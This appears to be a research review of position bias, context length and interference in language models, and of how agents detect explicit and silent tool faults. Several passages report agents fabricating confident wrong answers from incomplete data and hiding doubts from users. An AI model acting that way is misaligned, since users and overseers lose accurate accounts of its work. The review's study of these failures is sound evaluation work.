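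*An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (Huan and Yuan, 2026) is the most cautious of the three papers. It treats the layers as a continuous process and follows how a small change at each position affects the output, including during training. It finds that neither the causal mask nor residual connections alone force a U-shape. It derives a weak middle when the mask gives the start enough of an advantage, the residual path preserves an advantage at the end, and the other effects in the middle stay small. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the paper doesn't test whether production models meet them.

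Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, studied four models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3-8B, on windows of 10 words. From layer to layer, the last positions became more important and the first positions less so. Scrambling the words hardly changed the pattern. This seems to contradict the idea that more layers favor early text, but the study measured the importance of the vectors at each layer, not of the original tokens. By the final layer, the last vector already contains whatever the model took from earlier text, and the prediction depends on that vector alone. Late layers would therefore show a strong bias toward the last positions even if much of the information had come from the start.

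### The first 100 training steps

To see whether training removes the initial bias, Chowdhury trained a new Qwen2-0.5B for 100 steps, each on one 2,048-token window from a pool of 50 documents. Before each step, Chowdhury measured how much each position influenced the prediction for ten other documents. Within about 50 steps, sharp peaks appeared at particular places in the text, but the overall U-shape remained. The middle's influence weakened relative to the last token's.

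Chowdhury argues that the bias makes the network slower to learn to use text in the middle of the context, because the routes that carry little information forward from there also carry little of the training signal back.

The experiment covers only the very beginning of training, about 205,000 tokens. A comparison with the fully pretrained Qwen2-0.5B is more informative. In this small model, the U-shape persisted through ordinary training, and the ratio between the strongest and weakest positions rose from about 100 to about 1,000.

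Chowdhury acknowledges that influence averaged over many texts differs from the ability to find a fact. A model that used a passage in the middle only when a question called for it would show low average influence there, yet could answer every such question correctly. The pretrained model showed some learned routing of this sort. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, influence peaked at the boundaries between them.

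### Is a weak middle inevitable?

Chowdhury concludes that the weak middle is a "structural inevitability" but also says it is not insurmountable. The calculation shows a bias in a network with random weights. It doesn't show how a trained model behaves, because training changes the scores, and a high enough score can give a token a large weight at any position. In Kate and colleagues' tests, position mattered far more for some transformers than for others, and some current models show little loss in the middle.

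Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*. They extended the context window of Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens by training it on 200 billion more tokens, about a million times as many as in Chowdhury's 100 steps. At several stages of training, they hid a sentence about San Francisco in a long text and measured the model's perplexity, or uncertainty, on the correct answer to a question about that sentence. In texts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, perplexity was at first especially high when the sentence was 30 to 80% of the way through. Training substantially reduced this weakness.

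They also kept the distance from the sentence to the end fixed and added more text before it. Before the extra training, perplexity rose as the context grew, which is roughly what we would expect from dilution. After the training, perplexity stayed low at most distances. Training can therefore counter the effects of length as well as position, at least on a task where the question repeats the opening words of the hidden sentence.

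Accuracy was 100% after 50 billion tokens, but perplexity kept falling until about 150 billion, so a test that scores only right and wrong answers would not have shown part of this change. Mostly the same heads copied the sentence into the answer at each stage, but they copied it more reliably as training continued. Liang and colleagues conclude that the extra training strengthened a mechanism the model already had.

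Training a model to correct the imbalance directly may not be enough. In a small simulation with 48 positions, Huan and Yuan found an average influence of 3.23 in the first fifth of the text, 0.14 in the middle three fifths and 1.35 in the last fifth. Giving neglected positions more weight in the training objective raised the middle only to 0.16. Another method evened out how visible a change at each position remained at the last token. It raised the middle to 0.67 but reduced the last fifth to 0.18. The simulated network was far simpler than a language model, but the results show that correcting one measure of imbalance can leave another in place or create a new one.

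### Correcting attention for position

If position bias only distorts the attention weights, subtracting the distortion should reveal which text is relevant. Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, using a method that reorders documents. The model receives about 28,000 tokens of documents, only one of which contains the answer. The method measures how much attention each document gets as the model starts to answer, moves the documents with the most attention to the end, and can repeat this several times.

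Tang and colleagues expected that a single sort would be enough if they corrected the weights first. They estimated the usual attention at each position from the documents that received little of it, on the assumption that these were irrelevant. They then subtracted this estimate from the weights or divided by it. Accuracy over 600 questions per model was:

| Method | LLaMA-2-7B-32K-Instruct | YaRN-Llama-2-7b-64k |
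| --- | --- | --- |
| No sorting | 72.83% | 35.83% |
| One sort | 94.83% | 47.17% |
| One sort with correction | 94.83% | 55.83% |
| Five sorts | 95.50% | 70.67% |

On the first model, a single ordinary sort already put the right document at position 165 out of about 166 on average, which left almost no room for the correction to help. On the second model, which strongly favors recent text, the correction helped but closed only 37% of the gap between one sort and five.

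Tang and colleagues didn't measure what the repeated sorts added. Repeating the sort may help because each sort moves the right document closer to the end, so the model can pick up its content better the next time. Correcting the weights after a single pass can remove an average bias, but it can't recover a signal that was too weak to register.

The experiments used two old models and only one benchmark. An automated research system designed and ran them, with human review. It chose the correction's settings on the same questions it used for the final scores, which should have made the correction look better than it is. The correction still didn't match five sorts, so that failure is probably real. An agent can't easily use repeated sorting instead, because the order of calls and results in its history carries meaning.

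## How position and length affect current models

Position has little effect on many recent models in the test that first made models' weakness in the middle of long contexts well known. But large performance losses return when similar text surrounds the target, even in models released in 2026.

### Lost in the middle, 2023 and 2026

In *Lost in the Middle: How Language Models Use Long Contexts* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a stack of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Models did best when it was near the start or the end. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points when the document was in the middle.

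In October 2026, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with eight newer models. Each question came with 20 documents: the one with the answer and 19 drawn at random from the same dataset. The right document stood in place 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20. They used 500 questions in each of four languages. For six of the models, these are the gaps between the best and the worst position, in percentage points:

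| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Most models still had a shallow U-shaped curve, doing slightly better at the first and last positions than in the middle. For GPT-5.2 in English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points, or about ten answers out of 500. Chance alone would produce some gap, so these results show little evidence of a position effect.

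The table covers models that answered without a long chain of reasoning. When the DeepSeek models reasoned at length first, their curves became flatter. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which reasoning at length helped DeepSeek-V3.2. The ordinary version had failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 38% of them and had missed the most relevant document in 28%.

Position can matter even in short prompts. In the same study, moving the correct answer among four multiple-choice options changed DeepSeek-V4's score by up to 8.1 points when it answered directly, and by 1.5 when it reasoned step by step. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2's score varied by 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese.

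Small models can miss information even at the end of the context. *LongCrafter* (2026) also varied the position of the relevant document among 20. Models trained on older long-context datasets found it less often as it moved later, down to about 71% of the time for one based on Llama-3.1-8B and 40% for one based on Qwen2.5-7B. The same base models, when trained on LongCrafter's data, found it nearly every time at every position.

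The October study is an easy test because the other documents were drawn at random, so they would seldom be mistaken for the right one, and because the number of documents stayed the same throughout.

### Context Rot Evaluation

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, varied position, length and surrounding text together. Their framework, Context Rot Evaluation, changes the position of a whole problem rather than of a document that contains an answer. The problem is a grade-school math question from the GSM8K benchmark, placed in the middle or at the end of a context of about 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens. The filler is either other GSM8K problems with worked solutions, GSM8K problems without solutions, or unrelated prose from Wikipedia and the news.

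Nine models took the test, with 50 problems per condition. When the problem was at the end, every model solved at least 82% of the problems in every condition. The table shows the change in percentage points when the problem moved to the middle. The last four models in the table are the newer ones.

| Model | Worked solutions, 8K | Worked solutions, 32K | Worked solutions, 64K | Unanswered questions, 64K | Prose, 64K |
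| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | −86 | −84 | −94 | −88 | −32 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | −12 | −24 | −88 | −94 | +2 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | −12 | −20 | −34 | −48 | −14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −22 | −2 |
| Kimi k2.5 | +4 | 0 | −6 | −36 | −2 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −8 | −16 | −32 | −54 | not reported |
| GLM-5.1 | 0 | +2 | +2 | −50 | not reported |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −2 | −2 | −4 | −18 | not reported |
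| Kimi-K2.6 | +2 | −2 | +2 | −34 | not reported |

When the filler was worked solutions, MiMo-v2-Flash's score in a 64,000-token context fell from 96% with the target at the end to 8% with it in the middle. Three of the four newer models stayed within 6 points with the same filler. But when the filler was unanswered questions, all four lost between 16 and 56 points at every length. The loss didn't always grow with context length. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, lost 32 points at 8,000 tokens and 18 at 64,000.

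Unrelated prose barely hurt most models. The clear exception was Qwen 2.5-7B, an old and small model, which lost about 30 points at both 32,000 and 64,000 tokens when Zhang and colleagues combined two sets of runs. This is the study's best evidence that a model can do worse in the middle of the context even without similar text there.

With 50 problems per condition, differences of about ten points may be due to chance. Of the 27 comparisons with worked solutions, six were significant under a strict test. Repeating one condition with a different random seed changed DeepSeek-V3.2's result from 76% to 90%.

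### Weak position or the wrong problem?

Zhang and colleagues don't say how the prompt marks the problem to be solved. It must do so somehow, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro still solved the right problem 82% of the time in a context with room for hundreds of others. But if the mark is weak, some of the lost accuracy may come from the model picking the wrong problem rather than reading the middle of the context badly.

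The wrong answers also suggest interference from the filler problems. In the initial five models, 76% of errors at the middle position matched the answer to some filler problem, compared with 22% at the end. Most answers are small whole numbers, so many of the matches at the end are probably coincidences. When the filler was worked solutions at 8,000 tokens, every error Qwen 2.5-7B made matched the answer to the last filler problem. When the filler was unanswered questions, 57% of its errors matched some filler answer, but only 5% matched the last one. DeepSeek-V3.2 made few errors at 8,000 tokens, and fewer than a fifth of them matched a filler answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of what they call positional sensitivity may be interference from the other questions.

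At 8,000 tokens, adding a second copy of the problem at the end of the context brought all nine models to within 4 points of their accuracy with the problem only at the end. The models could simply solve the copy at the end, so this result shows only that the copy in the middle did no harm. At 64,000 tokens, the second copy fully restored accuracy in two of the four models tested, while the other two stayed 10 and 12 points short.

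Putting both copies in the middle is a better test of the cause, because it repeats the problem without moving it nearer the end. Kimi k2.5 still rose from 40% to 92% and MiMo-v2-Flash from 22% to 70%. The repeated problem may be easier to identify as the target because the others appear only once. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 4 points and Qwen 2.5-7B stayed at 4%, so difficulty identifying the target doesn't explain every loss. An error that a harness restates in a later message would benefit from both repetition and a better position.

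Similar text can also hurt performance when the target is at the end of the context. Zhang and colleagues placed multiple-choice science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark among unanswered questions. With the target question at the very end, three models scored 28 to 46 points lower than they did without filler. The researchers attribute this to confusion between the target and filler of a similar format. A fresh tool result also sits at the end of the context, and this favorable position evidently doesn't fully protect it.

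### Length when the right text is found

A model may perform worse in a long context even when it finds the right text. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted essays into short problems, between the evidence at the start and the question at the end. With contexts of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could recite both the evidence and the question word for word for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions, but its accuracy on the same questions fell by 24.2%.

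Du and colleagues then tried to remove every distraction. They replaced the essays with blank space and moved the evidence next to the question, but Llama and Mistral still lost up to 20% and 17%, respectively. When they hid 30,000 tokens of filler from the model's attention but kept the gap in position numbers, Llama lost 21 points on the knowledge questions and 50 on a coding test. GPT-4o, which they could test only with blank space, never lost more than 8.5 points on any task. All these models are now old.

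Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that blank space and hidden tokens are poor stand-ins for length, since hidden tokens leave a positional gap of a kind that models never meet in training. On the same kind of knowledge questions, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B scored:

| Filler, about 4,000 tokens | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text, visible | 57.5% |
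| The same text, hidden | 53.9% |
| Blank space | 36.0% |

Ordinary text did the least harm. The difference was larger when the model had to look up a number in a 32,000-token context. Its score fell by 46 points when the filler was hidden but did not fall when the filler was visible.

Liu has no visible-text results for the knowledge questions beyond 4,000 tokens, but Context Rot Evaluation has a similar comparison. When the problem was at the end of 64,000 tokens of prose, the first five models' scores differed by −10 to +6 points from their scores without filler. These differences are too small to distinguish from no effect with 50 problems. Length alone therefore seems to lower scores little when the whole problem is together at the end.

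In Du and colleagues' first experiment, the essays add length but also separate the evidence from the question, so the experiment doesn't test length alone. Agents face this kind of separation when, for example, the instructions at the start require a report to use live data, and 90,000 tokens later a tool returns figures with the note "served from cache". The note is easy to find at the end, but it is a problem only in combination with the instruction at the start. In Du and colleagues' tests, models did better when they recited the evidence and then solved the problem from the recitation alone. This raised Mistral's accuracy on math problems with 26,250 tokens of filler from 35.5% to 66.7%.

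Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, measures how much of the benefit of evidence survives in a long input:

recovered share = (score with the full context − score with no evidence) / (score with the evidence alone − score with no evidence)

If a model scores 20% without the evidence, 80% with the evidence alone and 65% with the full context, it recovers 45 of the 60 points that the evidence alone adds, a share of 0.75. In synthetic tests of open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters, putting the evidence in a long input reduced the recovered share. On more realistic questions that required several documents, though, the full context gave better answers than excerpts chosen by a search step, which can leave out needed information.

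Excerpts work better when a strong model chooses them itself. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.5 long inputs, either whole or as files that the models could search and read in parts. Across seven benchmarks, reading in parts raised GPT 5.6 Sol's scores by 1.0 to 30.9 points, while the effect on Opus 4.5's scores ranged from a 0.4-point drop to a 40.0-point gain. Some inputs were longer than Opus 4.5's 200,000-token window, which may explain part of its largest gains. Reading in parts also removes competing text, so the gains don't show the effect of length alone.

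Belcak and colleagues compared, on six agent benchmarks, full histories with histories that the harness compacted early and often. The scores never differed by more than 5.6 points. Either the full histories did little harm, or compaction hurt about as much as it helped. The full histories were fairly short, with a median of 17,000 to 32,000 tokens on two coding benchmarks.

Models' performance on real documents doesn't simply decline with length either. In *WildTrace* (2026), a set of 481 questions about whole documents, performance also depended on how the evidence was spread through the document. The six best models had trouble with some arrangements at medium lengths but could still handle others in the longest documents.

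Long agent runs fail more often than short ones, for several possible reasons. Xia, Wang and colleagues (*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, 2026) studied four open models that searched for answers to hard questions. As runs grew longer, accuracy fell, and the models more often gave up or gave a wrong answer while admitting doubt. Harder questions also need longer searches, so this pattern alone doesn't show that length causes the failures.

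Xia and colleagues removed parts of the older history while the agents worked. Removing the agents' old reasoning made their runs longer. On one benchmark, Qwen3.5-397B's average rose from 58,000 to 72,000 tokens. Yet overall, the agents less often gave up or gave wrong answers they were unsure of, so the content of the history evidently mattered as well as its size. Removing all of the older history almost eliminated both outcomes, but many more runs then never reached an answer.

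### Interference from similar text

In Liu's lookup task, similar text lowered accuracy even when position and length stayed the same. The context contains a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ends with a question about the river's code. The rest is either neutral text or more sentences of the same form about 51 different nouns. At 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time with neutral text, but only 11 to 21% of the time with similar sentences.

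Most of the drop in accuracy came from sentences that gave the river a different code. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, five small models were right 97 to 100% of the time when no sentence contradicted the target, and 25 to 52% of the time when at least one did. Sentences about other nouns lowered accuracy only a little. Every longer context contained a contradiction, so the separate effect of sentences about other nouns is unknown at those lengths.

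At 2,048 tokens, one rival code for the river cut the probability that Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the intended code by a factor of about 4, and six or more cut it by a factor of about 30. These figures overstate the failure, because a context with two codes for the river has no single right answer. A model that split its probability evenly among the codes would cut it by a factor of 2 with one rival and 7 with six. Liu also cites earlier work that asked for the latest of several values, which does have one right answer, and accuracy still fell toward zero as old values accumulated.

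Competing sentences also drew attention away from the target, as the softmax formula predicts. The share of attention remaining on the target explained 35 to 58% of the variation in Liu's measure of loss, while length explained 2 to 8%. This is a correlation, because Liu didn't alter the attention directly.

Liu advises removing conflicting statements before worrying about length. This is different from dropping the middle of a history because models use it poorly. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out that models may still need text that is hard for them to use.

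### A history full of harmless warnings

Suppose an agent runs a test suite 40 times, and each run prints a dozen warnings about outdated functions. The thirtieth run also prints a new warning that the suite could not reach the test database and skipped the tests that need it. The suite still passes. By the end, the context contains 480 harmless warnings and one that matters, all with the same label and much the same form.

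Noticing the database warning is like finding the unanswered questions in Context Rot Evaluation. The target looks like its neighbors, so the model has to work out which of many similar items calls for action. In Liu's task, sentences of the same form did little harm as long as they were about other nouns, but the question told the model which noun to look for, whereas no question mentions the database warning.

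Repeated status checks more closely resemble Liu's contradictions. If a tool reports "database: reachable" 29 times and then "database: unreachable" once, the old values conflict with the new one. An agent can resolve the conflict by taking the latest value, but only if it treats the reports as a sequence.

The comparison is imperfect because earlier harmless warnings are also evidence that such warnings can be ignored, so an agent that skips the new one may be applying a reasonable rule too broadly. Also, none of the experiments above used warnings or tool output, so they are only indirect evidence that agents might miss warnings.

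### What developers publish

Developers report little about how position and length affect their models. Zhang and colleagues checked the official documents for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 10 May 2026 for seven families of long-context benchmarks. None appeared in a main results table, though four of the 28 possible entries appeared in tables for a base model or for a smaller model used to test a design choice. By contrast, coding and agent benchmarks filled 20 of 28 possible entries in the main tables.

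The audit covers only four developers and omits MRCR v2, a benchmark OpenAI has published that is directly relevant to interference. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* describes the benchmark as a long conversation in which the user makes the same request several times and the model has to reproduce one particular reply. A good score would show that a model can pick out one of several near-identical items, though again only when the prompt says which one.

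### When nobody asks about the error

In all of these evaluations, the prompt states what the model should find or solve. An agent's task might be "make the tests pass", which doesn't mention a skipped database test. The agent has no instruction to look for a warning about that test and no question whose wording it could match to the warning.

According to Liu, the benchmark NoLiMa showed that accuracy declines faster with length when the question and the evidence share few words. *General Decision Models* (2026) used a multiple-choice version of NoLiMa and a second benchmark, BABILong, which hides short facts in book text. All three models tested, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, were less accurate at 16,000 tokens than at 4,000. On BABILong, all three also did worst when the fact was near the middle. The paper doesn't report NoLiMa results by position. Both benchmarks ask the model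 a question, so neither tests whether it notices something unprompted.

Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, comes closer to an agent's situation. Shin generated 64 radiology scenarios, each with a lung nodule and an unrelated emergency such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When the prompt asked for all significant findings, four models reported the emergency nearly every time. When it asked only for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they reported it this often:

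| Model | Emergency reported |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% |

In a smaller test with 24 scenarios, Claude Opus 4.8 still reported the emergency at least 83% of the time under narrow instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported it at most 9% of the time, and GPT-5 never reported it, though only nine of GPT-5's answers to the nodule request were usable. These differences between models are larger than almost any position effect in the October study.

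A model can notice a finding and still leave it out of its answer. Shin found that answers to a single narrow question averaged 189 characters and almost never mentioned the emergency. With three questions about the nodule, the answers grew to 1,046 characters, and Haiku 4.5 mentioned the emergency 88% of the time, though the OpenAI models still never mentioned it. Agents often write very little between tool calls, so their silence about an error is weak evidence that they missed it.

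A second model can catch what the first leaves out. Shin gave a stronger model the original scenario along with GPT-4o mini's report and asked it to flag critical omissions. It caught the emergency in all 24 cases and raised a false alarm in 12% of cases without an emergency. The scenarios were short, and Shin didn't test whether it mattered where the finding appeared in the text.

Telling a model that a failure has occurred can also affect whether it treats the failure as anomalous. In one part of *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), three open models all flagged a failure as anomalous when the prompt announced it, but they differed when they had to recognize it on their own.

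Some silent faults leave a model even less evidence because the problem is missing text. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and Moore (2025) gave models an original document and an edited copy and asked which parts were missing from the copy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, scored 69.6% on a measure that penalizes both missed omissions and false reports, although the contexts averaged only 5,000 tokens. An agent whose search result lacks some records usually has no complete copy to compare it with, and nobody tells it that anything is missing.

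*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a design that would suit a test of whether models notice errors. Each of 14 models receives a conversation that may have been altered, followed only by a request to continue helping with the task. Graders then record whether the model continues as if nothing were wrong, asks to verify something, or corrects the problem. Researchers could test the effect of position by adding filler before or after the altered passage, without asking a question that reveals the error.

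## Explicit errors and wrong values that look normal

An agent can recognize an explicit error just by reading it, but to recognize a silent fault, it has to compare the result with something else, such as earlier text, its own knowledge or the answer to a second query. In tests that inject both kinds of fault, agents miss the silent ones far more often.

### What the agent has to compare

A model can sometimes detect a wrong value because the result contradicts itself, as when a fuel reading exceeds the tank capacity on the next line. In other cases the model's own knowledge is enough, though models don't always rely on it. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered web-search results to name the wrong animal as the first to orbit the Earth. All 14 models they tested could name Laika without a tool, but several gave the false answer after searching.

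In other cases, only older text shows that a value is wrong, so the positions of both the value and the older text matter. With an explicit error, only the position of the error message would matter. In the earlier example of a 60-call agent whose context grew by 1,500 tokens per call, call 3 might return a customer's payment number and a later call might return a different one. The two numbers would be 3,000 tokens apart if the later call were call 5, and 85,500 tokens apart if it were call 60.

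In *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a false value stands out more when the true one is already in the context. They used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on retail customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ²-bench. In each task they kept the history fixed and altered one order record by inserting another customer's payment number, inserting a false order status, or replacing the whole record with an error message.

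They then measured how unexpected each version was to the model. Surprisal is the average of −log *P* over the tokens of a result, where *P* is the probability that the model assigns to each token. Xu and colleagues calculated it with and without the history:

*G* = surprisal given the tool description and the history − surprisal given the tool description alone

With the true record, which fits the history, *G* was negative in all 53 tasks. The false payment number raised *G* in 30 of the 31 tasks where the true number appeared earlier in the context, and in none of the six where it didn't. The false order status raised *G* in only 26 of 46 tasks. To recognize a wrong status, the model has to understand what the customer said or what the shop's rules imply, not just match strings.

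A surprising value did not always change the model's next action. Among tasks where the model's next action was not already almost certain, the error message changed the most likely action in 15 of 22, the false status in 6 of 20 and the false payment number in none of 16. When later steps are also counted, the error message led the model to read the data again in 16 of 28 changes. The false status never led it to do so, and 9 of the 15 changes it caused were to actions that modify data.

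Xu and colleagues tested only one small model, on only six tasks in one domain. They also didn't vary the distance between the true and the false value, so they showed that the earlier text matters but not how far back it can be and still matter.

### Kraishan's 1,920 trials

Kraishan most directly compares how often agents notice each kind of fault. The 24 tasks came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark whose tools are working programs, including a file system, a trading account and a travel-booking service. Six models attempted each task twice without a fault and twice with each of four faults. Two of the models repeated everything with an extra instruction, for a total of 1,920 trials. In some trials, the fault never occurred because the agent didn't call the affected tool, which left 1,694 trials for analysis.

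| Condition | Noticed | Recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Corrupted value | 58.8% | 60.4% |
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |

The three explicit errors require different responses, but agents noticed them almost equally often, 91.3% overall. This fits the idea that reading the message is enough to notice the error.

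The 26.8% covers only fault-free trials in which the call under review succeeded. In fault-free trials where that call returned a genuine error from the test environment, agents acknowledged the error 90% of the time.

Corrupted values hardly affected recovery, but recovery depends only on the final state of the environment. An agent that reads a wrong account balance and passes it on to the user can still count as having recovered.

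### Sensitivity and false alarms

A noticing rate depends partly on how readily an agent reports problems. An agent that called every result suspicious would notice every fault. Signal detection theory separates this readiness from the ability to tell faulty results from sound ones. It assumes that every result produces some amount of suspicion and that the agent reports a problem when suspicion passes a threshold. Suspicion follows one bell curve for sound results and another, equally wide, for faulty ones. The sensitivity measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the centers of the two curves, in standard deviations:

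d′ = *z*(share of faulty results reported) − *z*(share of sound results reported)

The function *z* converts a share into the matching point on a standard bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means that the agent can't tell faulty results from sound ones at all. Kraishan does not report d′, so the following values are a new calculation from the published rates:

- Explicit errors: *z*(0.913) − *z*(0.268) = 1.36 + 0.62 = 1.98
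- Corrupted values: *z*(0.588) − *z*(0.268) = 0.22 + 0.62 = 0.84

With a d′ of 0.84, a randomly chosen corrupted result would look more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For explicit errors, the figure is 92%. The difference matters more if false alarms are harmful. If agents raised their threshold until they reported only 5% of sound results, and d′ stayed the same, they would notice 63% of explicit errors but only 21% of corrupted values.

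These values are rough. They pool six models, and bell curves describe explicit errors poorly, since an error message is either there or not. The rates are also uncertain, with 95% intervals of 46 to 71% for corrupted values and 18 to 37% for sound results.

### Matched faults in other benchmarks

In Kraishan's trials, each agent reached the fault by its own route. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, instead gave ten recent models identical histories from e-commerce workflows. Each history ended with a correct value, a plausible wrong value or an open failure, and the agent then continued freely. Asking the original tool again would normally return the correct value. There were 167 such sets of three, and the ranges below are across models:

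| Last value in the history | Noticed | Task success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | not reported | 72–83% |
| Plausible but wrong | 21–34% | 28–40% |
| Open failure | 47–59% | 51–56% |

The noticing rates are lower than Kraishan's partly because the definition is stricter. To count as noticing, an agent had to identify the problem and act on it. Agents noticed wrong numbers 34% of the time, but noticed categories that were too broad or too narrow only 10% of the time. In one example from the paper, a profile tool lists a user's interest as "blockchain" when the user mostly watches local football. The value looks normal unless the agent compares it with the user's viewing history.

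Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, introduced a benchmark called ToolMaze, which has 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. It combines explicit and silent faults with temporary and permanent ones. A temporary fault affects only the first call, so calling again solves it. A permanent one requires another tool or, if there is none, stopping and saying so. With a prompt that warned of tool failures, nine models recovered at these average rates (the rates for silent faults follow from the gaps that Zhu and colleagues report):

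| | Temporary fault | Permanent fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Silent | 27.7% | 17.6% |

ToolMaze measures recovery, so these figures don't directly show how many faults the agents noticed. But a temporary silent fault is as easy to repair as a temporary explicit one once the agent suspects it, so most of the 54-point gap probably comes from agents that never suspected a fault. The gap is smaller for permanent faults because even explicit ones are hard to work around.

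Larger models did not recover much better. Among the six open models, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a success rate about 18 points higher on fault-free tasks but a recovery rate only 5 points higher.

An incomplete result can lead to more wrong answers than an explicit error. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* tested four agents on real files and databases. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38% of runs ended in a confident wrong answer. In one of these runs, the agent added up the half of the rows it received and reported a total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. When the tool refused permission, 15% of runs ended in a confident wrong answer, and 78% ended with the agent reporting that it couldn't get the data or giving no result.

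### Doubts that don't reach the answer

Kraishan compared three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, with non-reasoning counterparts from the same families: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and two versions of Qwen3. All are now old models. Over 450 matched pairs of trials, the reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Recovery did not differ significantly.

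The difference in noticing was clearest for Qwen3, at 16.6 points. For DeepSeek it was 4 points, which could be chance. DeepSeek-R1 also sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so those calls never ran. Three pairs are too few to conclude that reasoning models in general notice less.

The measure may also miss some of what agents notice. Kraishan's judge went by what the agent said after the result, so it could miss a doubt that appeared only in the model's hidden reasoning. Such doubts were common when Yang and colleagues looked at runs in which two Qwen3 reasoning models had accepted a wrong number from a code-running tool. In their reasoning, the models mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of these runs and the correct number in 73% and 64%. Yet across the models and the two tools examined, only 4.2% of the answers that contained a wrong value included a warning to the user about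 it.

A model's activations can also reflect a fault that its answer ignores. Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on three models' activations just after the code tool returned its first result. Given one correct and one corrupted result, the classifier would rank them correctly more than 99% of the time. A d′ of 0.84 corresponds to 72%, but that figure comes from different tasks and models, and the classifier was trained specifically to make this distinction.

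By other measures, reasoning helps. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B adopted 58% of plausible wrong search results, compared with 76% for the ordinary version. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, stopping agents from reasoning step by step raised the share of made-up answers by 8.3 percentage points. These studies scored the final answer, which an agent's doubt can change even if the agent never states it.

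### Asking agents to check results

To test a simple remedy, Kraishan also repeated the two Claude models' trials with an added instruction to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what they expected. The models noticed 60.6% of corrupted values without the instruction and 59.6% with it, which was not a significant difference.

This seems to contradict an older result. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave models an arithmetic problem and the output of a broken calculator. A short warning that the tool could be wrong, with a request to verify its output, raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% when it reasoned step by step. GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 86% to 89%.

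Sun and colleagues' models had a single output to examine and little else to do, whereas the agents in Kraishan's trials had to notice a wrong value in the middle of a task, without being asked about that result. In Sun and colleagues' study, GPT-4 was right 92% of the time without a warning when asked only to accept or reject the output. If its errors were split evenly between false alarms and misses, that corresponds to a d′ of about 2.8. Warnings made the smaller models reject many correct outputs, so the share of errors caught would overstate the benefit of the warnings.

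Later studies of agents found effects between these extremes:

| Study | Instruction | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yang and colleagues, search | Verify conflicting results with more tool calls | Wrong values adopted: 75.4% → 70.0% |
| Yang and colleagues, code tool | The same | Wrong values adopted: 40.2% → 30.4% |
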